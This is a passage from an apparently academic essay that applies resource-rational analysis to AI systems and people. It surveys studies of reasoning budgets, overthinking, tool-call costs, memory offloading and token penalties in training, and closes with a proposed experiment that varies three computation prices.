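With α at 0.1, for example, a run that uses twice its allowance scores 0.93, and one that uses ten times its allowance scores 0.77. Failed runs receive no penalty, so that the agent can explore.

Training that penalizes computation only on successful attempts departs from resource rationality, because an agent uses computation on failed attempts too. Suppose a problem has a 2% chance of success and the penalty for attempting it equals 5% of the reward. If the penalty applies to every attempt, the agent should skip the problem, since trying would lose 3% of the reward on average. If the penalty applies only to successes, the agent should try, since it would gain 1.9% on average. Such training shortens successful work but gives the model no reason to abandon a hopeless problem, so it could leave the persistence described in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* unchanged.

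Other methods train the model to choose how much to reason. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response by choosing no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it used 76% fewer tokens. Responses with no reasoning or short reasoning were more accurate than those with long reasoning, which suggests that the model kept long reasoning for harder problems. This resembles Lieder's account, in which people use a quick forecast to choose among strategies.

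Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take and decide whether to attempt it. They then used reinforcement learning on sets of problems that shared a strict total limit. Scores improved in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. Poor allocation therefore seems to come at least partly from what training rewards, and not from an inability to learn to allocate better.

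### Too much reasoning and too little

Researchers call it overthinking when a model keeps reasoning after it has done enough work to answer correctly. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only adds tokens, from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it after further reasoning. Both occur in recent models. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods* (2026) reports average overthinking rates between 41% and 74% for six models on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

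Verbose overthinking is a mistake only if tokens have a price. Harmful overthinking lowers accuracy, so it is a mistake even if computation is free. More reasoning effort can also bring little benefit. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that raising GPT-5.5's effort from high to an even higher setting on a set of graduate-level science questions increased the share of spending that went to reasoning from 76.7% to 85.5%. It describes the accuracy gains from such increases as small.

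Underthinking means dropping a line of reasoning too soon, which a model can do even in a long response. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 study, incorrect responses contained 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between ideas 418% more often. Some of this difference may reflect harder problems, but in the six-problem contests with tools, the models had already solved the relevant problems alone. At the 80% budget, four of the six models most often missed problems that the reference would have given budget to because they stopped after partial progress. At the 20% budget, most models missed such problems mainly because they had used the budget on others.

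Agents can perform better with a separate step for deciding what work to do next. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) added such a step to three leading models, and performance improved in every matched comparison at the main budgets, on four benchmarks. The new agents used more of their budgets and built later work on earlier results, which suggests that the original agents had left useful computation undone.

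### Human heuristics by design

Designers can also deliberately give a machine human-inspired heuristics. Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose this for moral decisions in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should settle what to do by asking what they would all agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement in full is rarely practical, so they propose that an AI system approximate it by following an existing rule, asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, simulating a negotiation between the people affected, or consulting them.

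The system should choose the method m that maximises

𝔼[Δu₁ · Δu₂ · … · Δu_N] − C(m)

Each Δu is one person's gain from the resulting arrangement, and C(m) is the cost of reaching it by method m. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone. If two people gain 4 each, the product is 16, but if one gains 7 and the other 1, it is 7. The formula needs an agreed unit, because measuring the same gains in tenths of a unit multiplies the product for two people by 100, making any fixed cost 100 times smaller relative to it.

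Levine and colleagues tested part of the idea with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research collaborator's protected file without permission when the collaborator can't be reached. In the easy cases, following the usual rule was right. In the hard ones, everyone would benefit from an exception. The researchers gave four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, different instructions:

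- When told to follow rules, the models used few tokens and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones.
- When told to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always right but used the most tokens.
- When told to choose between these methods according to the stakes and how unusual the case was, they mostly used rules for easy cases and negotiation for hard ones. Their accuracy and token use fell between those of the other two.

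These results show that a prompt can get a model to vary its effort sensibly between cases. They give less support to the moral judgments, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and based them on what a negotiation would produce. Every hard case also called for breaking a rule, so the test could not show whether negotiation would lead a model to break rules it should keep.

The proposal gives machines a reason to share human heuristics even if they don't have human limits. People write short rules and expect others to understand their purpose. A sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" may allow a doctor's car through but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend. A machine that treats the rule as a rough summary of what people would agree to can interpret it as they do. Even if the machine could work out every case from scratch, it would still need to understand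 the shortcuts of the people around it.

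## Tools and external memory as changes in cost

An agent can also reduce its own computation by using tools and external memory. A calculator, a search engine, a code interpreter (which runs programs the agent writes) or a file of notes adds to the operations the agent can perform. In the resource-rational equation, this enlarges the set of available heuristics, H_B. Each new operation has its own delay, price and error rate, and the agent has to read the result. If the agent searches for a fact, for example, it no longer needs to store that fact, but it has more text to process.

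### Recall, calculate or look up

Suppose someone asks an agent for a country's population density. The agent can recall the figure, recall the population and area and divide them with a calculator, or search for the figure online. The net value of option i is

pᵢ · V − cᵢ − λ · tᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance of a right answer, V is what a right answer is worth, cᵢ is the tool's price, tᵢ is the delay and λ is the opportunity cost of a second. The table uses invented figures, with λ at 0.2 cents.

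| Option | Chance of being right | Price | Delay | Net value if V = 1¢ | If V = 5¢ | If V = 20¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 0 | 0 s | 0.60¢ | 3.00¢ | 12.00¢ |
| Calculate | 75% | 0 | 1 s | 0.55¢ | 3.55¢ | 14.80¢ |
| Search | 95% | 1¢ | 5 s | −1.05¢ | 2.75¢ | 17.00¢ |

The agent should recall when a right answer is worth less than about 1.3 cents, search when it is worth more than 9 cents, and use the calculator in between. Answers from the calculator are right only 75% of the time because it cannot correct a population or area that the agent misremembers.

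An agent can do better if it knows which facts it recalls correctly. Suppose it always gets the same 60% of the figures right from memory and the other 40% wrong, and can tell which are which. It can then recall the first group and search for the second, giving the right answer 98% of the time at an average cost of 0.8 cents. With V at 5 cents, that is worth 4.1 cents per question, more than any single option in the table.

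### When looking takes longer

People make similar trade-offs within seconds. Gray, Sims and colleagues, in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (2006), asked people to copy a pattern of eight coloured blocks on a computer. A grey box hid the pattern until they moved the mouse over it. The third experiment divided 110 people into six groups, each with a different wait before the box opened. The table shows averages for four of the groups.

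| Wait before each look | Looks per pattern | Length of first look | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 1.6 s | 2.0 |
| 0.8 s | 3.7 | 2.4 s | 2.9 |
| 1.6 s | 3.5 | 3.6 s | 3.1 |
| 3.2 s | 2.9 | 4.6 s | 3.6 |

As the wait for each look grew, people looked less often and memorised more each time. With a wait of 3.2 seconds, 5.6 looks per pattern would have meant about 18 seconds of waiting, whereas 2.9 looks meant about nine.

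Some psychologists had argued that people avoid using memory whenever they can look instead. Gray and colleagues argued that people minimise total time, whether they spend it looking or memorising. They used reinforcement learning to find the fastest strategy for a simulated person with typical human speed and forgetting, and that strategy closely matched what people did. They acknowledged that the experiments alone do not rule out a mild preference for looking.

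Saving time on each step can waste time overall. In an earlier experiment that Gray and colleagues describe, people programmed a simulated video recorder. Some had to memorise the programme details first, while others could check them on the screen at any moment. Those who could check often relied on half-learned details instead, made more errors and took more attempts to succeed.

*Predicting Short-term Remembering as Boundedly Optimal Strategy Choice* (Howes, Duggan and colleagues, 2015) tested whether each person finds the memory load that suits them best. Participants copied appointments from an email program into a calendar. They first practised with lists of three to nine names, which showed how quickly each person could copy lists of each length once errors were counted. They then chose their own list lengths. In the first experiment, 40 people chose the length that was best for them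 55% of the time on average. They chose one name fewer than their best length 8% of the time, and one name more 17% of the time.

In a second experiment with 20 people, half earned one point per name and chose lists of 5.1 names on average. The other half earned disproportionately more for long lists and chose 7.0 names on average. These experiments varied the payoff for remembering, not the cost of looking, but they are also evidence against the idea that people use as little memory as possible. Of the 13 people across both experiments who persistently chose the wrong length, ten chose lists too long.

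### Too many reminders

People do seem to rely too much on outside help when they can set reminders. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, had people drag numbered circles off a screen in order, while remembering that certain circles had to go to a particular side. Each of these special circles earned 10 points if they relied on memory. If they used reminders, by moving the circle next to the correct side as soon as it appeared, it earned between 2 and 9 points. The two options are equally good when reminders earn

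10 · (accuracy from memory) / (accuracy with reminders)

points per circle. Someone who is right 60% of the time from memory and always right with reminders should therefore use reminders whenever they earn more than 6 points.

In the first experiment, 82 people received no feedback during practice. They were right 65% of the time from memory and 97% with reminders, so they should have switched to reminders at about 6.7 points, but they switched at 5.1. They had predicted that they would remember only 47% of the circles. If that had been correct, the best switching point would have been 4.9, close to the one they used. Another 82 people predicted their score before each of five practice rounds and then saw how they had done. They became more confident and switched at 6.3 points, when 7.1 would have been best.

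These averages suggest that people choose fairly sensibly given their beliefs about their memories, but that those beliefs are too pessimistic. The evidence from individuals is weaker. Confidence helped predict reminder use only in the group without feedback. Ngai and Gilbert also cite a study in which false feedback changed people's confidence but not how much they offloaded. In their second experiment, with 416 people, the training again reduced the excess, but making predictions without feedback did not.

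Ngai and Gilbert report that paying people for good choices reduces their excess use of reminders, which suggests that the excess comes partly from avoiding effort and not only from misjudged memory. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* (Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues, 2022) found that people's use of reminders was closer to optimal when the task presented reminders as a loss instead of a gain.

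### Needless calls and missed ones

Language models also misjudge when they need tools. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave 16 models school mathematics problems with and without tools. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools. Gemini 3 Pro used tools almost equally often on easy and hard problems, with 0.86 calls per easy problem and 0.88 per hard one. The tools raised its accuracy on hard problems from 12% to 63% but lowered it on easy ones from 98% to 86%. They lowered accuracy on easy problems for 14 of the 16 models.

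Chance could explain part of these changes. If the same eight attempts are used both to classify a problem as easy or hard and to score it, some problems will count as easy because the model was lucky, and its score on them will tend to drop next time whether or not it uses a tool. Frequent tool use is also not always a mistake for a model that cannot tell easy problems from hard ones. Based on Gemini 3 Pro's figures, its tool use would raise overall accuracy on any set of problems where more than about 18% were hard.

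Models also fail to make tool calls that would help. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. It counted a tool as necessary if the model made at least one mistake in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38% of problems and missed necessary ones on 4%, while Llama-3.2-3B made needless calls on 15% and missed necessary ones on 39%. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B missed necessary calls more often than it made needless ones, so a general tendency to overuse or underuse tools doesn't explain the errors.

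This definition of necessity is strict and ignores the tool's price. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten attempts, but 95% accuracy may be good enough if calling the tool is expensive.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed a tool. In most cases where the model made the wrong choice about using one, the probe was correct. They conclude that models often detect the need for a tool but fail to act on it, though a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information.

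### How much a search is worth

A model that needs help may not get it from a search, so need alone doesn't justify searching. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both need and benefit in *To Call or Not to Call*. In one test, which comes fairly close to everyday use, models had to describe 500 people, places and other subjects that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model scored how factual the descriptions were, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared never searching, always searching, letting the model decide, and a hindsight policy that searched only when doing so had improved the answer. The table shows results for four of the seven models, with the share of subjects searched in brackets.

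| Model | Never | Always | Model decides | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was deciding case by case. GPT-OSS-120B would have scored 0.04 higher by always searching, but whether that gain justifies the extra searches depends on their price. At 2 cents each, they would add 1.4 cents per subject, which is worthwhile only if a perfect description is worth more than 35 cents.

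GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from searching on average, although the hindsight policy gained 9 points. Part of that gain is due to chance, which inflates results chosen in hindsight, as it did in the six-problem contests.

When GPT-OSS-120B already had a highly factual answer, requiring it to search made the answer worse 32% of the time. Searching improved poor or middling answers only 44% of the time.

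Wu and colleagues trained small networks to predict from a model's internal numbers whether it needed help. When there were only enough searches for 40% of the subjects, giving them to the subjects with the greatest predicted need raised the scores of five of six models above what they achieved with their own searches, and left the sixth unchanged. The comparison favoured the predictor, because it ranked all the subjects in advance, while the models' own searches were counted in the order they were made until the limit was reached. Predicting whether a search would help was much harder. A model's internal numbers contain information about what it knows, but the benefit of a search also depends on what the search engine returns and how well the model uses it.

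### Training with a price on calls

Training that rewards only right answers gives an agent no reason to avoid needless tool calls. Zeng and colleagues found that the number of rounds of tool calls rose by 65% during such training. The lack of a penalty explains why needless calls persisted, but not why they increased. Perhaps calling tools helped on hard problems and the habit spread to easy ones, as seems to have happened with the agents that searched whenever they saw a meaningless tag.

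When Zeng and colleagues rewarded efficiency as well as correctness, rounds of tool calls fell by 67% in a 7-billion-weight model and 61% in a 32-billion-weight one, with similar accuracy. They also tried a method with no explicit reward for efficiency, in which they took pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, one with few calls and one with many, and trained the model to prefer the one with few. In a 32-billion-weight model, this cut tool use by 83% and raised accuracy by 3%, so most of the original calls would not have been worth making even if they had taken no time or compute.

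### Showing an agent its budget

Agents often stop long searches too soon. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents with two tools, one that returns search results with short extracts and one that opens a whole page. Their Budget Tracker adds a note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. They tested it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions that require persistent searching. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the cost of tokens and tool calls combined.

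| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Right answers | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

With a limit of ten calls, the tracker raised the cost of a question by 1.6 cents and accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which works out to 64 cents for each additional right answer. With a limit of 100 calls, it improved the average score in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, though some of the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

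A budget is only an upper limit, so if every call costs money, an agent may be right to leave some calls unused. Liu and colleagues instead treat the standard agent's unused calls as a failure to notice its budget. Calls can also have an opportunity cost, even when nobody pays for them individually. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that over 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once in a given week. If those agents share a quota, a call by one leaves fewer for the others.

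Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system called BATS. It sorts the clues in a question into those that help find candidate answers and those that help check them, and keeps a checklist of finished and failed steps. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it against each clue, then accepts it, continues or tries another approach, depending partly on the remaining budget. With 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%.

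Much of this gain came from making further attempts after finding an acceptable answer. A version that stopped at the first acceptable answer scored 18.7%. However, BATS also outperformed a standard agent that used the same number of calls on repeated attempts and took the most common answer. Good allocation cannot replace skill at searching, as OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for this kind of work, scored 51.5% on the same questions.

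### When the context fills up

Every search result adds text that the model processes again at each later step. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and each returns 2,000 tokens. The results contain 100,000 tokens, but the model processes 2.55 million, because the first result is in its context 50 times, the second 49 times, and so on. If the agent replaces every ten results with a 500-token summary, the total falls to about 600,000. Developers usually charge less for text that the system has recently processed.

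It is less clear how much a long context lowers accuracy. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop on easy problems to the useless text that tools add, but did not test this separately, for example by adding the same amount of text without a tool call. In the six-problem contests, irrelevant problems in the prompt made little difference. The location of the text may matter more than its length, since transformers have a position bias.

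Summaries can also discard something the agent needs later. Liu and colleagues compared the standard agent with SLIM, a system that periodically summarises its progress. SLIM scored lower in six of nine comparisons, higher in two and the same in one. BATS also summarises, and it scored higher than the standard agent in all nine. But it also plans, checks its answers and makes several attempts, so the summaries may not be the reason for its higher scores.

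### Storing everything and reading a little

An agent can avoid this loss by keeping the full text outside its context and reading only parts of it. In a common design, software divides documents into passages and gives each a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's and copies them into the context. Other agents search their files by keyword and open the ones that look relevant.

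Suppose an agent has a million tokens of notes. At $2 per million tokens, reading them all would cost $2, and they would not fit in a context window of 256,000 tokens. Retrieving five passages of 500 tokens each costs half a cent. Suppose these include the passage the agent needs 80% of the time, and a second search with different words would find it in half of the remaining cases. The second search then adds 10 percentage points for another half cent, so it is worthwhile if finding the passage is worth more than 5 cents. Storage hardly affects this calculation, so the agent economises on searching and reading, as the theory predicts when storage is cheap.

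The results for web agents partly support this prediction. With 100 calls allowed for each tool, the standard agent made 14.2 searches per question but opened only 1.4 pages. It mostly relied on titles and short extracts as a shortcut for deciding what to read. This might be a sensible way to save effort or a cause of missed answers, and the figures don't show which.

An agent's performance also depends on how well it judges which information to rely on. Removing the checking step from the version of BATS that stops at the first acceptable answer lowered its BrowseComp score from 18.7% to 15.4%. Removing the planning step instead lowered the score less, to 17.0%. The searches that made GPT-OSS-120B's good answers worse also suggest that models sometimes rely on a search result when they should rely on their own memory.

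Even with plentiful external storage, an agent has to decide what to keep in its context, because space there is limited. When BATS replaces its record of a search with a summary, it has to choose which findings to keep, much as the people copying blocks chose how many to memorise. If the full record stays in a file, the agent can recover an omitted finding with another lookup, provided it realises that something is missing.

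## Whether the theory is easier to test on AI systems than on brains

Psychologists who test resource-rational analysis have to estimate how much time and effort thinking takes a person, often from the same behaviour they want to explain. With an AI system, researchers can count the operations and set the penalty for each one. That makes an artificial agent a better test subject in several ways, but only if researchers know which limits and penalties shaped it, and for most language models they don't.

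### What an experimenter can control

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that people write a model's training objective, so researchers know exactly what the system was optimised to do, whereas nobody can write down the equivalent for a brain. Knowing the objective can lead to sharp predictions. For example, because pretraining favours common text, a model should count more accurately when the answer is a common number. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if it was 29. Counting to 29 takes no more work than counting to 30, so the amount of computation required could not alone have predicted this difference.

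Researchers can also rerun an AI system from the same state. A person who has solved a puzzle remembers it, but a language model can start every attempt with the same weights and an empty context. In the six-problem contests, Wang and colleagues could therefore compare each model's results with its own results on single problems.

Ku and colleagues compare activation patching with optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control selected neurons. Patching can change any activation inside an open model, and the researcher can undo the change afterwards. Researchers can also retrain a small network from scratch with one thing changed, whereas they cannot repeat a person's development.

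Developers can even put a price on thinking. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training penalty on every reasoning token. The prompt states an effort level b, and the penalty shrinks exponentially as b rises. The report motivates this with a formula for the preferred length of reasoning:

ℓ⋆ = argmax over ℓ of { p(ℓ) − k(b) · ℓ / L }

Here p(ℓ) is the chance of solving the problem after ℓ tokens, k(b) is the penalty at effort b, and L is a fixed reference length. This is the resource-rational equation applied to the decision of when to stop.

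Suppose the probability of a right answer after ℓ tokens, p(ℓ), is 0.9 · (1 − e^(−ℓ/5,000)), a right answer is worth 1, and the penalty per thousand tokens is 0.02. The model should stop after about 11,000 tokens, with an 80% chance of being right. If the penalty halves, it should continue to about 14,450 tokens, with an 85% chance. Each further halving adds the same number of tokens, so if the penalty falls exponentially as effort increases, length should rise linearly with effort.

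On eight benchmarks, raising the effort from 25 to 100 made responses two to three times as long. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but by only 1.3 points on a science test where the model had little room to improve. A stricter test of the theory would measure p(ℓ) for each problem by cutting the reasoning off at several lengths, then check whether the model normally stops at the length the formula gives.

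*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) notes that a penalty of this kind changes the overall amount of computation but does not set a precise response length. This is inconvenient for a developer who needs fast replies, but useful for an experimenter because the theory then has to predict the length.

### Whose cost counts

Thinking takes a person's own time and effort. With a language model, the developer pays for training once, and the provider pays for hardware and electricity every time the model runs. The model itself bears neither expense, and its nearest equivalent to a person's time and effort is a penalty in its training reward.

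Limits on computation during learning and during use can favour different heuristics. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes models that recovered the ability to count letters by reasoning in writing, which took more computation as the number of letters grew. Their weights did not change, so they had to recount on every trial. The alternative is amortisation, which means doing most of the computation during learning so that little is needed afterwards.

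Suppose a recount takes 200 tokens at $10 per million, and $10,000 of extra training would make it unnecessary. Each recount costs a fifth of a cent, so the training pays for itself after five million questions. The provider of a popular model should pay for the training. Until then, recounting may be the best heuristic for the model with its current weights.

Ranking systems by the number of tokens they use can also give a different order from ranking them by what they cost to run. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had the better trade-off between accuracy and tokens, but versions of Qwen with 4 billion weights were far cheaper to run.

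If the relevant cost is the one in the training reward, predictions about an agent depend on exactly what that reward penalizes. The penalty in *FrogNano* counts the tokens an agent writes, including its tool calls, but not the tool output it reads. This training rewards the agent for writing less but not directly for reading less, although the provider pays for both. A researcher who used the provider's costs would therefore predict more skimming than the training encourages.

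Two penalties on length can favour opposite behaviour. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a training run that uses up its token budget ends with no reward for correctness. An agent unsure how long a problem will take should therefore leave a safety margin. DeepSeek's penalty has a maximum, and once a response reaches that maximum, further tokens don't increase the penalty. An agent past that point should continue as long as there is any chance of success.

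### Models trained without a price on tokens

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model whose training rewarded correct answers in the right format and did not penalise length. For such a model, the theory cannot predict how long a correct answer should be, only that the model should use more tokens whenever they help. Consistent with this prediction, both response length and performance jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 late in training.

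Training can also create unintended incentives about answer length. R1-Zero's training method, GRPO, compares several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that GRPO divides each answer's influence by its length. If a wrong answer scores −1, each token in a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001, but each token in a 10,000-token answer gets only −0.0001. GRPO therefore discourages wrong answers less when they are long, and among right answers it favours short ones.

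Liu and colleagues argue that this may explain part of the growth in response length that others took for improved reasoning. When they removed the division and made another adjustment, wrong answers stopped getting longer. The same bias might help explain why reasoning models' failed attempts at ARC puzzles were longer than their successful ones. A researcher who knew only the stated reward would have missed this bias. *Ring-Zero* attributes longer responses to a different way of averaging over tokens, so the direction of such a bias can depend on a line or two of code.

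The missing penalty is also a problem for Hu and colleagues, who concluded from the variable puzzles that resource rationality emerges without any explicit penalty for computation. They explain the models' choice of strategy partly by the working memory needed to keep track of many possible pairs. This demand limits people, but a model can write the list down, using tokens that its training did not penalise. Researchers who choose the relevant demand after seeing the behaviour have the same freedom that a critic of the human research objected to.

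### From a machine to a person

Even when a cost is well defined, people and models may behave alike for different reasons. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, divide the comparison into four stages. Researchers adapt the human task for the model, state which model output corresponds to which human measure, compare the results, and repeat the comparison with other models or altered versions of the same one. The second stage requires what they call a linking hypothesis, such as the assumption that reasoning length corresponds to human response time.

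A match in a single model shows at most that such a system could produce the behaviour. The fourth stage can show which features are necessary for it. If networks satisfice only when memory use is penalised, for example, psychologists have a reason to test whether people satisfice more under a heavy memory load, though the network result can't replace that experiment.

Human text in the training data makes these comparisons harder. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model R1-Zero started from, already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait", which it could have learned from human text. R1-Zero's tendency to stop and check its work may therefore not come from reinforcement learning alone, even though that stage used no human demonstrations.

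Many leading models are also closed, so outsiders can study only their behaviour. Levine and colleagues measured computation in tokens in their moral reasoning tests because token counts track price and time, and operation counts were not available to them for commercial models. But the amount of computation per token varies. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, uses 8 billion weights for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Hu and Wang suggest that the depth of processing each token needs may be a better measure of effort.

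The theories used for comparison have limits too. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that cognitive models are often built for one kind of task and do not extend easily to open-ended language. For now, a small game with known costs is a better setting than open-ended language for testing competing explanations.

### An experiment with three prices

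Researchers could train their own networks on a game with four bets. Each bet hides a payoff from 0 to 100 points, with every value equally likely. The payoff comes as a short calculation, and working it out takes one run of a small subnetwork, so every look uses real computation. The agent can look at several bets in parallel, or wait for one result before deciding whether to look again. It can also take a bet unseen. Training would maximise

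𝔼[payoff − s · looks − r · rounds − m · payoffs kept]

where s is the price of a parallel sample (one look), r is the price of a serial step (one round of looks), and m is the price of keeping one payoff in memory until the next round. Comparing payoffs within a round is free. Binz and colleagues recommend meta-learning for building resource-rational models because it makes a learner's complexity easy to control, and the same approach would work here.

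A low and a high value for each price give eight combinations. For each one, the researchers would train perhaps ten networks with different random seeds but the same design, size and number of games. No network would see any human choices. The best heuristics follow from arithmetic, so the researchers could register these predictions before training began:

| Price per look | Price per round | If memory is free | If keeping a payoff costs 10 |
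|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Look at all four at once and take the best | The same |
| 0 | 20 | Look at all four at once and take the best | The same |
| 5 | 0.1 | Look at one at a time and take the first above 68; if none qualifies, go back to the best | Look at one at a time and take the first above 61, then 57, then 50; otherwise take the last unseen |
| 5 | 20 | Take a bet without looking | The same |

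In the third row, another look costs 5.1 points in total. If the best payoff so far is x, another look raises it by (100 − x)²/200 points on average, which is less than 5.1 once x passes 68. With free memory, the threshold for accepting a bet stays at 68 because the agent can return to an earlier bet. With expensive memory, a refused bet is lost, as in Simon's house sale, so the threshold falls as the bets run out. The last bet is worth 50 points on average if the agent takes it without looking, so the threshold for the third is 50. Working backwards gives thresholds of 57 for the second bet and 61 for the first.

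Satisficing should therefore appear in only two of the eight combinations. If looks carry no penalty, the penalty for each round should make no difference, because one round is enough. A second game, in which each payoff depends on the one before, could test shortcuts that save serial steps, since looking in parallel would not help.

The researchers would then repeat all eight combinations with networks that had first learned to predict text. Half of these networks would learn from computer-generated text and half from the same amount of human writing, including commentary by people who had played the game when looks were expensive and rounds were cheap. Those people would have had good reason to satisfice, so a network that only imitated them would satisfice whatever the prices were.

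### Results that would count against each account

It would count against the cost account if networks trained without human text ignored the prices, or satisficed when looks were free. The researchers would first have to rule out a failure of training. They could start a new network with the predicted heuristic already in place and see whether it scored higher. If it did, the prediction about the best heuristic was right, but ordinary training had failed to find it. If a network found a better heuristic than the predicted one, the researchers had misdescribed what the hardware could do. Some of the finer predictions would probably fail, since free memory adds only about 1.5 points per game in the third row.

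The imitation account would lose support if networks trained without human text satisficed in the third row, and those trained with it stopped satisficing once looking carried no penalty. It would gain support if only the networks trained with human text satisficed where doing so brought no benefit, and kept doing so after long training. A shortcut that appeared whatever the penalty for looking, with and without human text, would count against both accounts and suggest that the network's design or the training method was the cause.

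Another group of networks could train with all three penalties set to zero. The theory predicts that these networks will find the highest payoff, but not how many rounds they will take. If they still consistently used few rounds, that would be some evidence that economy emerges without a penalty, although the reason may instead be that a single round is easier to learn.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. The small networks that learned take-the-best were not trained on human choices, but they were penalized only for the complexity of their weights. The Sokoban agent gave up points for serial steps, but its parallel computation and memory were fixed. Cross-tuning changed the training text but not the cost of computation. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) is the closest counterpart in people. It derives its predictions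 from simulated learners with many combinations of memory and computation limits, without fitting those learners to the participants.

No published study appears to have varied all three resource penalties independently. Deriving the predictions for larger games would require a computer. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers one possible framework, in which forming a memory is itself part of the decision problem. Researchers could also start the human-text condition with an open language model to test whether a network with billions of weights responds to the same penalties.
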